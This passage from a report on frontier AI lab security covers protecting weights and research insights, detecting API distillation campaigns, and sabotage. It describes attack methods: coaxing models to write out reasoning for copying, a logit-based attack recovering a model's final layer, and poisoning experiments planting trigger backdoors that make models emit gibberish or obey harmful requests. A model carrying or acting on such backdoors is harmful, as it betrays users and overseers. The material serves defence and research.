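SL5 would slow a laboratory down. Researchers could no longer code interactively next to the weights, and every new program that touches the weights would need testing and a signature first. Thiergart warned that the extreme separation of information in most secret American programmes would reduce productivity too much. She added that US security clearances take too long for the industry, that laboratories can't replace their many foreign staff, and that few engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. In May 2025 she informally estimated that most frontier laboratories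 were between finishing SL2 and reaching a solid SL3, so SL5 was a long way off.

Supporters of government help point out that companies cannot buy some kinds of protection. An intelligence agency may know that a job applicant has contact with a foreign service, which no lawful private background check would reveal. The US government also has stronger network encryption devices than the SL5 standard requires, and a programme of trusted chip suppliers. Thiergart wants US intelligence agencies to test laboratories' defences. She also proposes rewards for companies that reach SL4 or SL5, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. Since a company bears only part of the harm from a theft, as Nevo argued, it has little reason to pay for all of this protection itself.

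One objection is that government help could bring the slow procedures that Thiergart wants to avoid. Another is that a government that vets the staff and supplies the equipment gains power over the developer. Goodin notes that it is unclear whether a government could order a cloud provider to attack its own protected machines. Foreign customers may see that possibility as the threat they want protection from. A third objection is that a lead of a few months may not justify spending billions of taxpayers' money. Thiergart replies that even if China caught up, each side would still have a strong incentive to sabotage the other's models, and that a laboratory might never recover from sabotage at a critical moment. Her reply depends on the disputed expectation that AI will soon speed up its own development dramatically.

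The case for government support is strongest for help that only a state can give, such as warnings about particular people, tests by skilled attackers and access to better equipment. Such help costs little compared with a data centre and does not require the government to run the laboratory. Paying for whole facilities is harder to justify until someone has built one and shown that researchers can work in it.

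A small developer can't build any of this, but it can use some of the ideas. It can keep its keys with a different provider from the one that stores its weights, so that no single dishonest administrator can get both. It can ask its cloud provider where its servers are, who can open them, and whether it can restrict the release of keys to particular machines. If it plans to hand a dangerous model to a better-protected organisation, it should hand the model over before training ends, so that the late checkpoints are protected too.

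## Keeping research methods and source code from leaking

Developers have to protect their algorithmic insights as well as their model weights. These insights exist as code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that each form is open to a different attack. Securing the code repository, for example, does not stop a spy from reading a document or questioning a researcher.

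Size protects research insights much less than it protects model weights. Limiting outgoing data to 1 megabit per second could delay the theft of a trillion-weight model for months, but a two-kilobyte description of a training method would get through in 16 milliseconds. Some insights are larger, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. However, the study found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. For example, someone could explain the core of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in a casual conversation.

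This makes some simple kinds of spying worthwhile. The study lists 44 attack vectors, including six that are not on RAND's list for model weights: former employees, elicitation (drawing out secrets in friendly conversation), surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. In a 2016 experiment that the study cites, security testers tried to read sensitive information in the offices of 46 companies. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes.

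### Where the insight security levels come from

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' July 2026 study draws on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, a search of the literature for real cases, and interviews with eight experts. Ten experts attended the workshop and ten more contributed separately. For a "gap analysis", experts judged which attackers could use each route and which defences would stop them. The researchers then compared the scores for attacks and defences to find levels that were too weak or too strict.

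The resulting levels summarise expert opinion, and nobody has measured how well they work. The study describes the experts' main disagreements but omits their scores for each route, so outsiders can't check how the scores led to the levels. Only one participant listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the group probably knew more about attacks than about how much security rules slow research.

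The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) match the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights.

| Level | Attacker | Main additions | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection; no openly accessible test models; confidentiality agreements that cover insights | Very small |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing only with those who need to know; encrypted devices; exit procedures; security training; protection for whistleblowers | Small |
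| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with codewords; sensitivity labels; no personal devices or USB drives; monitoring of unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Standard state operations | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two-person access; publication reviews; travel rules; shielded rooms | Large |
| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | Staff confined to one top compartment; no remote work; government clearance or similar; possibly housing on site | Security takes priority over convenience and keeping systems running |

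Each security level for insights includes the ones below it and builds on the corresponding protection for weights. A developer that thinks attackers mainly want its weights can still aim for a higher level for them than for its insights, for example SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights.

The study finds that ISL1 and ISL2 resemble good industry practice, which most frontier developers may already follow. But ISL2 includes need-to-know sharing, which the study calls a meaningful departure from the open culture of many organisations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a company can protect its products well but its trade secrets poorly, and reports that at least two frontier companies have had research stolen. A developer should therefore check who can open its research documents before assuming it has reached ISL2.

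### Deciding which insights to protect

The developer can rank its insights by how much each would save a rival, how long it will stay useful, and how soon others will discover it. An insight that works on many models and chips ranks higher than one that fits a single system. Hiding something that customers can see for themselves achieves little. For example, users of a reasoning model can see that it works through a problem before answering, but not how the developer trained it to do so.

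Records of failed experiments are also worth protecting, because they could save a rival some of the cost of research. In the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that DeepSeek spent a few million dollars on its model, but that both DeepSeek and Anthropic spent billions on the research around their models.

In a hypothetical example, a developer finds a training method that cuts the computing power needed by a third, and a rival spends $300 million a year on training. If the rival steals the method, it can get the same results for $200 million, saving $100 million a year until it would have found the method itself. If that would have taken only three months, the theft saves it $25 million.

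A rival that can't buy enough chips can use the method to get 1.5 times as much computing from the chips it has. DeepSeek's head expected to get 16,000 Huawei chips. With the method, they would do the work of 24,000, which is still far short of the 200,000 he wanted.

Amodei estimated that the cost of a given level of model intelligence falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, the method's gain equals about three and a half months of progress in efficiency. But frontier developers also increase their computing power. The study cites estimates that methods improve threefold and training compute grows fivefold each year. At that combined rate, the gain equals less than two months of progress.

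Suppose that 100 people know the method and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 63%. If only ten people know it, the chance falls to about 10%, which lowers the rival's expected gain by roughly $53 million a year. If the restriction slows 100 researchers by 10% and each costs $1 million a year, it costs the developer $10 million a year. The restriction is worthwhile if the developer values keeping a dollar from its rival at 19 cents or more.

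If a minor trick would save a rival only 1% of its computing costs, restricting access to it prevents an expected gain to the rival of about $1.6 million, so the restriction would probably not be worth $10 million. A developer should therefore reserve strict secrecy for the few insights that would save a rival much more.

### Limiting who knows the whole

Compartmentalisation means dividing up knowledge so that people see only what they need for their work. The study gives the example of a researcher at a fictional laboratory who chooses training data and wants to know how the data affects the efficiency of a secret training recipe.

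An employee outside the training team might have a question about the training recipe. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL2, her manager asks the training team, whose leader sends a summary that answers her question. At ISL3, the summary goes through a logged channel, and the first transfer between the two teams triggers an alert. At ISL4, two people have to approve the transfer, and her copy carries a unique mark that would identify it if it leaked. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and two people supervise the delivery of the summary on a removable drive.

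She gets what she needs at every level because her work requires only the answer, not the method used to reach it. Most of the benefit of the ISL2 version comes from separating the two, which a small firm can do without buying anything.

A developer can also divide a single project between teams. *AI Integrity* (2026) suggests having one team filter spam out of training data while another looks for hidden messages, so that an insider on either team can't understand the whole process. Dividing the work also helps when a developer uses several methods together. If three independent methods each cut computing needs by a third, a rival with one of them still needs 67% of the original computing power, compared with 30% for a rival with all three.

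However, someone has to combine the pieces, and a spy will want to recruit that person. According to the study, researchers often need to combine insights from several fields, which makes ISL5's ban on anyone belonging to several top compartments particularly hard to follow. In a firm with four training engineers, strict separation could also leave only one person knowing a method, and the firm would lose it if that person resigned. At least two people should know each important method, and the firm should keep an encrypted written copy.

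### Code repositories and meeting records

Each sensitive project should have its own code repository that only current project members can open. The developer should log large downloads and remove people's access when they change projects. It should also look for old experiments and abandoned versions of the code, which may contain the same secrets as the current version. Under ISL3, engineers copy unfamiliar outside code only onto a separate machine, because flaws in version-control software can let hostile code run while it is being copied.

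AI coding assistants can get around these restrictions. An assistant that can search all of a company's code may show an employee code from a project the employee isn't allowed to open. In 2025 researchers demonstrated CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract code and passwords from private repositories. A developer should give an assistant no more access than the person using it has. ISL4 bans assistants that send code to an outside company.

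Meeting records can be more useful to a spy than code, because they may explain why a method works and what the team plans next. In 2023, an intruder in OpenAI's forum learned about the company's technology only from staff discussions. Recordings, transcripts, slides and photographs of whiteboards should have the same access list as their project, and a deletion date. If the team uses an outside transcription service, that company also holds the confidential information.

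### Departures, visitors and contractors

When an employee leaves, ISL2 requires the developer to promptly close all their accounts, collect company devices, confirm that no company data remains in personal accounts, and remind them of their continuing duty of confidentiality. The developer should also check download records from well before the resignation, since Linwei Ding copied Google's files for about a year. Former employees may not realise that something they know is secret, so a manager should tell them which topics they still can't discuss.

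Developers have limited legal protection against former employees using what they remember. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that trade secrecy has become the default legal protection for algorithms, but that it doesn't cover information that others already know or can easily find out. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), contracts may stop former employees from disclosing specific information, but not from using their general expertise elsewhere. An engineer who leaves without the code still has a good sense of which experiments are worth trying, so the developer's best protection is to limit what each engineer learns on the job.

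Visitors should meet staff away from research areas so they can't see screens or whiteboards. The same caution applies to builders and cleaners. The study cites a 2004 case in which Australian intelligence agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and planted listening devices in the cabinet room.

A spy may be able to learn about a developer's research without visiting. Researchers like to discuss their work, and a stranger at a conference can ask questions that sound like ordinary professional interest, so staff should agree beforehand what they may talk about. A front company may also propose a joint research project, an investment or a takeover to learn technical details. The developer can show prospective partners, investors or buyers what its model does without explaining how it trained the model.

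Contractors need the same limits as employees, and the breach at Mercor showed that a supplier can expose a developer's practices. A small firm can start by listing every outside company that can read its code, documents or chats, including its cloud provider and the vendor of any security tool that scans its code. It can then remove unneeded access and contractually require the remaining companies to report breaches and delete data when the work ends.

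### Slower research and fewer publications

The experts in the study largely agreed that strict secrecy protects insights and is expensive, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost. *AI Integrity* notes that companies already forgo many security measures because of lost productivity.

Supporters of openness can point out that today's models rest on published research, such as the transformer and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes and build on the work, and a ban on publishing may drive away researchers who want a public reputation. Amodei said that Anthropic had published all its work on interpretability so that others could benefit.

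Supporters of secrecy reply that some methods give a rival a lasting advantage. According to the study, someone who had stolen the human-feedback technique before its publication could have used it to improve every later model. Some post-training methods are also cheap enough for a small group to use on an open model, perhaps to give it dangerous abilities. The study takes no position on which insights developers should share.

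Developers can publish some work and withhold the rest. For example, a paper on how a model fails a safety test can often leave out the training recipe. ISL4 requires a review only for papers, blog posts and social media that might touch on sensitive areas. A deadline for reviewers would prevent long delays. A company might also use the review to hide embarrassing safety results, so someone outside the product team should help decide what is published, and staff need a protected way to report concerns.

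### Fair treatment of foreign staff

Under the study's ISL5 rules, only people cleared by a single country may access specific insights, which may not be routinely shared with foreign staff. The main argument is that a foreign state can threaten an employee's relatives within its borders. A government may also find it harder to check someone's past in a country that won't cooperate.

A company that treated a connection to China as a warning sign could do serious harm by putting many colleagues under suspicion. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites research showing that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had Chinese undergraduate backgrounds, though where people studied doesn't determine their citizenship.

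Nationality is also a poor way to find spies. Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, two of the recruited insiders the study mentions, were American citizens who worked for US agencies. Montes acted out of political conviction and Hanssen for money. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 employees, 300 of them from a rival country, and two of its three spies are in that group. An employee from that country is then almost five times as likely to be a spy as anyone else, yet suspecting the whole group would wrong 298 people and miss one spy. People who feel distrusted may also be less willing to report an approach from a foreign intelligence service, and the developer badly needs those reports.

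*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes two ways to vet AI researchers in sensitive roles. One is to extend government clearances to them, and the other is to use parts of the clearance process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance. The second is probably easier to use for foreign staff. A developer can apply the same checks to everyone who joins a compartment and investigate conduct, such as unexplained downloads, regardless of nationality. Employees should have a chance to explain themselves before they lose access. Employment law may forbid decisions based on national origin, so the developer should get legal advice before considering nationality. The study includes no nationality rule below ISL5, so it does not support a general ban on foreign staff at a company aiming for ISL2 or ISL3.

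## Detecting and limiting the copying of a model through its own interface

A rival can distill a model through its API and so benefit from the developer's research without recruiting an employee or reading a secret document. The developer can't withhold the model's answers, because customers pay for them. It has to tell copying apart from ordinary use, and make copying slower and more expensive without making the service worse for other customers.

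### How distillation works

Distillation transfers abilities from a "teacher" model to a "student" model in roughly four steps.

1. The student's developer writes prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as fixing faulty code.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It discards bad answers, for example code that fails a test.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved answers token by token, much as in pretraining.

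In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model to produce 10,750 bilingual examples for further training of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes the project in its account of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

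The most valuable output is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Suppose the answer to a maths problem is 42. The answer alone gives the student model only one or two tokens to learn from, and the student might learn a wrong method of reaching it. A chain of thought of 2,000 tokens also shows which steps to try, how to check them and when to give up on an approach. The student can then use the same method on other problems.

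Providers therefore often hide the raw chain of thought or show only a summary. An attacker can get around this by asking the model to explain a finished answer step by step. The explanation may differ from the reasoning the model used, but a student model can still learn from it if it is correct.

The teacher model can also score the student model's own attempts, and training then reinforces the attempts that score highly. These scores may be only a few tokens long, so a detector that looks for long answers would miss this kind of copying.

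### Recovering real weights through an API

A distilled student imitates the teacher but has different weights. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an API could also leak some of the real weights. A model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs gave customers the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let them raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers combined these two features over many queries to work out every token's score.

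A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but if all their scores come from 2,048 internal numbers, the scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways. The researchers counted these ways to find how many internal numbers there were, then used linear algebra to recover the last layer in a mathematically equivalent form. This cost less than $20 for each of two small OpenAI models, and they estimated it would cost under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used model.

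After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, for example by limiting how customers could combine the two features. The attack doesn't expose the other layers, which hold nearly all the weights. In a trillion-weight model with 8,192 internal numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last layer has about 819 million weights, less than 0.1% of the total.

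A small developer with its own API should still return token probabilities only to customers who need them. These probabilities also help with distillation, because they show how the teacher model scored the alternatives to each token it chose.

### Anthropic's accusation in February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed company account of such copying. Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

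Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria and write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored topics. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

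Anthropic says it identified each laboratory with high confidence, using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. However, the announcement contains no records that outsiders could check, and Anthropic competes with all three companies.

### The White House memorandum and the September advisory

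On 23 April 2026 the White House issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on this kind of copying. In it Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of running coordinated campaigns against American models. He says they use tens of thousands of proxy accounts and "jailbreaking techniques" (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

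Kratsios wrote that copying lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also conceded that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities. The administration promised to help American companies identify the copying campaigns. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank memo, argues that the government still needs specific ways to hold those who copy the models accountable.

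The NSA, CISA and FBI published technical details on 8 September in joint advisory AA26-251A. They accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The table combines the summaries in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

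| Company | American models it allegedly copied | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Several versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT; Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work and agent skills for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Coding, mathematics and agent skills for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and agent skills for Qwen |
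| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models; the coding tool Claude Code | Training data for M2 |
| StepFun | Several versions of Claude and GPT-5 | Coding and agent skills for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Chains of thought |

Several of the models on DeepSeek's list, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out months after the original R1 and V3, so they could only have helped to train later versions. The advisory repeats the story of MiniMax's switch within 24 hours, so it may not be fully independent of Anthropic's account.

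According to the agencies, the companies buy access through "transfer stations", grey-market services that resell American models far below the official price. The operators pool premium subscriptions, spread requests across them to stay under usage limits, and remove identifying information. A central system sends each request to whichever account, cloud platform or reseller is available and cheap. A flat-price subscription used day and night can provide far more answers than the same money buys through the API, which probably explains some of the low prices.

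### Who is behind the copying, and how much it achieves

The advisory says the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that this is an inference and the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. The documents Reuters reviewed encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for Chinese industry, but do not instruct companies to copy American models.

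The Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, describes research on distillation by institutions linked to China's military, some of it aimed at evading detection. This is evidence of military interest in the technique, but it doesn't tie the military to any of the six companies' campaigns. Google Cloud reports that in 2025 Google observed attempts to extract its models' reasoning, but no direct attacks on frontier models by the advanced hacking groups it tracks.

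China denies the charge. When American officials raised it in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that the United States has turned a technical dispute into a new round of technology controls.

The regulators are right about distillation, since Anthropic says that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. American companies object to the false accounts and to the breach of their terms, which restrict using the output to train competing models. CyberScoop notes that authors and artists are suing these same companies for allegedly training on their work illegally. That weakens the companies' moral position, but it doesn't excuse opening accounts under false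 names.

People also disagree about how much ability the copying transfers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers copying the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

If the 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens of output, they produced 16 billion tokens. That is about 0.1% of the 15 trillion tokens that might be used to pretrain a large model, so copied answers can't replace pretraining. They can matter much more in post-training, where developers use far less data. The Shanghai researchers considered 10,750 examples worth training on. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of how much a laboratory gained, and DeepSeek's share of under 1% may have been more useful than it looks.

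Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed person who blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. That suggests both that Z.AI depended on copying and that the safeguards work, but it is a single anonymous account, and large training runs often finish late for other reasons. A proper test would compare two models trained in the same way except for the copied data, and only the companies themselves could run it.

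### Linking accounts that work together

Anthropic's 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account. Over three months, that is about seven a day, which is normal for an office worker. A limit of 100 exchanges a day would not affect such an account. Usage varied widely between accounts, though. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If there were 500, each sent about 6,800 on average.

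A provider therefore has to find accounts that work together. It can link accounts that share a payment card, an internet address or nearly identical prompts, then examine each group as one customer. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and had identical patterns and coordinated timing. Anthropic also describes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest an attempt to copy that skill.

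Attackers can use a different card and address for each account, but disguising their prompts is harder because the prompts have to cover the skill they want to copy. They can still reword prompts or hide them among ordinary requests. The Jamestown Foundation describes work at the University of Science and Technology of China on removing the unusual features that a model's defences are designed to detect.

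Help Net Security and SecureWorld list the warning signs from the advisory. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation, illustrated in the right-hand column.

| Warning sign | An honest customer who might show it |
|---|---|
| Use around the clock, with no idle periods | A company whose software agent works overnight |
| A new subscription that reaches its limit at once | A researcher testing the model |
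| Many accounts that behave alike | A university class doing the same exercise |
| Thousands of queries or more on one topic | An insurer processing claims |
| Sudden changes in identifying data | A traveller who connects through a private network |

Banning accounts early makes copying more expensive, even if the attacker keeps opening new ones. If each account costs $20 to set up, 24,000 accounts cost $480,000. A provider that banned each one after 100 exchanges instead of 670 would force the attacker to open 160,000 accounts for the same 16 million exchanges, at a cost of $3.2 million. A large laboratory could still afford that, but it would also need many more false identities and payment cards.

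### False alarms and secretly worse answers

A hypothetical provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to copyists. Its detector has a recall of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the copyists' accounts, and it wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. It therefore flags 21,600 copyists' accounts but also about 100,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one in five flagged accounts belongs to a copyist, because innocent accounts outnumber copyists' accounts by more than 400 to 1. For 90% of flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 4,200 innocent accounts.

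Judging linked accounts as a group is much more reliable than judging each one alone. The same detector would flag about 90 of 100 linked accounts if all belonged to copyists, and about one if all were innocent. A provider that acted only when at least 20 were flagged would almost never be wrong. This assumes that the detector's errors are independent, but a class of 100 students doing the same exercise could set off 100 false alarms at once. A member of staff should therefore review a group before the provider acts against it.

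These numbers matter because the agencies suggest that providers give suspected copyists worse answers without telling them. A provider can shorten the model's reasoning, present correct information through a different line of reasoning, vary the style, or switch the account to a weaker model. Copyists who aren't notified may waste money training on the inferior answers instead of moving to another account.

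In the example, a provider that did this after a single flag would secretly give worse answers to about 100,000 honest customers. A firm that uses the model to check contracts might miss a clause because of the shorter reasoning, and wouldn't know it had anything to appeal. SecureWorld adds that legitimate heavy users may wonder whether their provider is downgrading their answers, now that the advice is public.

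A skilled copyist may still notice the change by sending the same test questions through many accounts, and can then drop the accounts that give poor results. Few honest customers run such tests, so those who receive worse answers may keep receiving them for longer than the copyist does. A firm that depends on someone else's model can protect itself by running a fixed set of test questions every week and asking the provider about any sudden drop in quality.

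The agencies say that providers should tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes, but a provider can tell only those it recognises. A safety test can look much like copying, because it may involve thousands of similar, difficult questions from a new account. A student who runs a test without registering could be given a weaker model without knowing it, and publish the results under the name of the stronger one.

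Customers can react badly to secret safeguards, as Anthropic found in June 2026. When it released Claude Fable 5 that month, it promised to tell users whenever it passed a distillation-related request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* pointed out that Anthropic had also added safeguards that its launch post didn't mention, for requests about developing frontier models. On 11 June Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong trade-off" and said that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 as well. WinBuzzer (2026), which reported the apology, describes the silent safeguard as a measure against distillation, but Anthropic's statement refers to frontier model development.

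Secret changes are reasonable for a group that the provider's staff have confirmed as copyists. For accounts it only suspects, the provider can ask for proof of identity, slow the account down, or openly switch it to a weaker model. These measures warn a copyist, who then has to pay for another account, but they let an honest customer object.

### Making each answer less useful for copying

Some measures apply to every customer, so they don't depend on identifying the copyist. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which limits API customers' ability to rewrite earlier parts of a conversation. This makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic also restricts moving conversations from advanced models to weaker ones with fewer safeguards.

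The change inconveniences some honest customers. Anthropic warns that they may need to adjust software that shortens long conversations, inserts reminders or changes the model's tools partway through. Programs that run agents for hours often do all three.

The advisory also suggests differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to a model's output. Computer scientists developed it to hide whether any one person's record is in a dataset, by limiting how much that record can affect the result. It is less suited to hiding a model's general skill, which shows across thousands of different answers. If the noise is independent each time, an attacker can also reduce it by repeating a question and averaging the answers. Averaging 100 answers cuts the random error to a tenth. More noise would make this harder but also make the answers worse for every user.

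Identity checks are probably more useful. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people copying its models exploited most often. Honest students and small firms also use these routes, so a provider should offer them a quick way to prove who they are.

A small developer can keep raw chains of thought on its own servers, set usage limits for each paying organisation instead of each account, and require approval for unusually heavy use. If its product passes questions to a larger laboratory's model, it should watch for customers who use the product only as a cheap route to that model. Otherwise it could unknowingly become a transfer station and lose its access to the model when the laboratory notices.

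### Sharing warnings between providers

Copyists spread their requests over several providers and cloud platforms. If a group splits 4,000 related requests a day equally among four providers, each sees only 1,000 and may find nothing unusual. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had recently begun sharing information to detect such campaigns. The Fudan scholars say the companies do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

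The agencies recommend that providers share internet addresses, domain names, the names of reselling services, query volumes and timing patterns. Providers can do this without showing one another what customers wrote. They should investigate shared warnings rather than automatically ban the customers involved, because one provider's false alarm could otherwise shut an honest customer out of every major model.

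The advisory doesn't say who should organise wider sharing or what legal protection participants would have. This omission is an obstacle because the providers are competitors, and lawyers may worry about agreements to refuse the same customers. The bill that The Straits Times describes encourages a government-supported sharing centre. Until one exists, a small provider outside the industry's arrangement can pass its evidence to its cloud provider and to the laboratory whose model it uses.

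### Proposed sanctions

The same bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would have the US government assess copying campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April 2026, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. It had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A separate bipartisan bill would have NIST write guidance on countering distillation, Johnson (2026) reported in October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Zhou wrote that, as of mid-October, Washington had not put any Chinese model company on its trade blacklist for distillation.

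Supporters of cutting off copyists' access to American chips or banks argue that this threat would give companies more reason to stop than technical defences alone, since a banned account is cheap to replace. Whether the threat would work depends partly on proving who ordered the copying, which proxy services make difficult.

In the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), critics object that the sanctions bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. These private contracts differ between companies and can change often, so a provider could affect who faces federal sanctions by rewriting its own terms. The critics want the law to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to protect open-source development and safety research. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the sanctions list,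 because it might otherwise rely on accusations from the accused company's competitors.

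## Preventing sabotage: poisoned data, altered models and injected instructions

To sabotage a model, an attacker has to change the text it learns from, its weights, or the material it reads while it works, whereas copying a model only requires reading its answers. A state could make these changes through public training data, data bought from suppliers, downloaded base models, the training system, or the web pages, emails and tool results that a deployed model reads.

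Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing against sabotage, because the attacker sends data into the network. The amount of data can also be small. In one attack described below, researchers changed 32.8 million weights, which is about 66 megabytes at two bytes each and takes under nine minutes to send at 1 megabit per second.

Attackers often try to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a state might want a coding model to write flawed programs for one foreign ministry and sound ones for everyone else.

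### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining data up to then, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). It tested whether an attacker could succeed with a fixed number of poisoned documents, however large the training set. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be about nine million documents of the length used in the experiment.

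The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, mostly on about 20 tokens per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each set-up three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document combined ordinary text with the trigger and a run of random tokens. A poisoned model should therefore write normally until the trigger appears, then produce gibberish. They chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining.

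They measured the damage by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. Text was visibly damaged when perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of a 13-billion-weight model's training data.

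The researchers found the same pattern with two other behaviours. They made a partly trained open model switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. For Llama, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

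The study is good evidence that a larger dataset does not dilute the poison, but it does not show that an outsider could put a backdoor into a commercial chatbot. It assumes that the poisoned documents get past the developer's filters, and the largest model tested had 13 billion weights. More complicated behaviour, such as writing subtly flawed code, might need more documents. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

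A 2026 demonstration used far fewer examples to poison a model during fine-tuning. Katie Paxton-Fear, of the software security company Semgrep, got an open model to reliably write code with a serious security flaw after ten poisoned examples, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. The work cost under $100 and took about an hour, and larger models were easier to corrupt than smaller ones. But she ran the fine-tuning herself, whereas a spy would first have to get the ten examples into someone else's data.

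### Getting bad text into the training data

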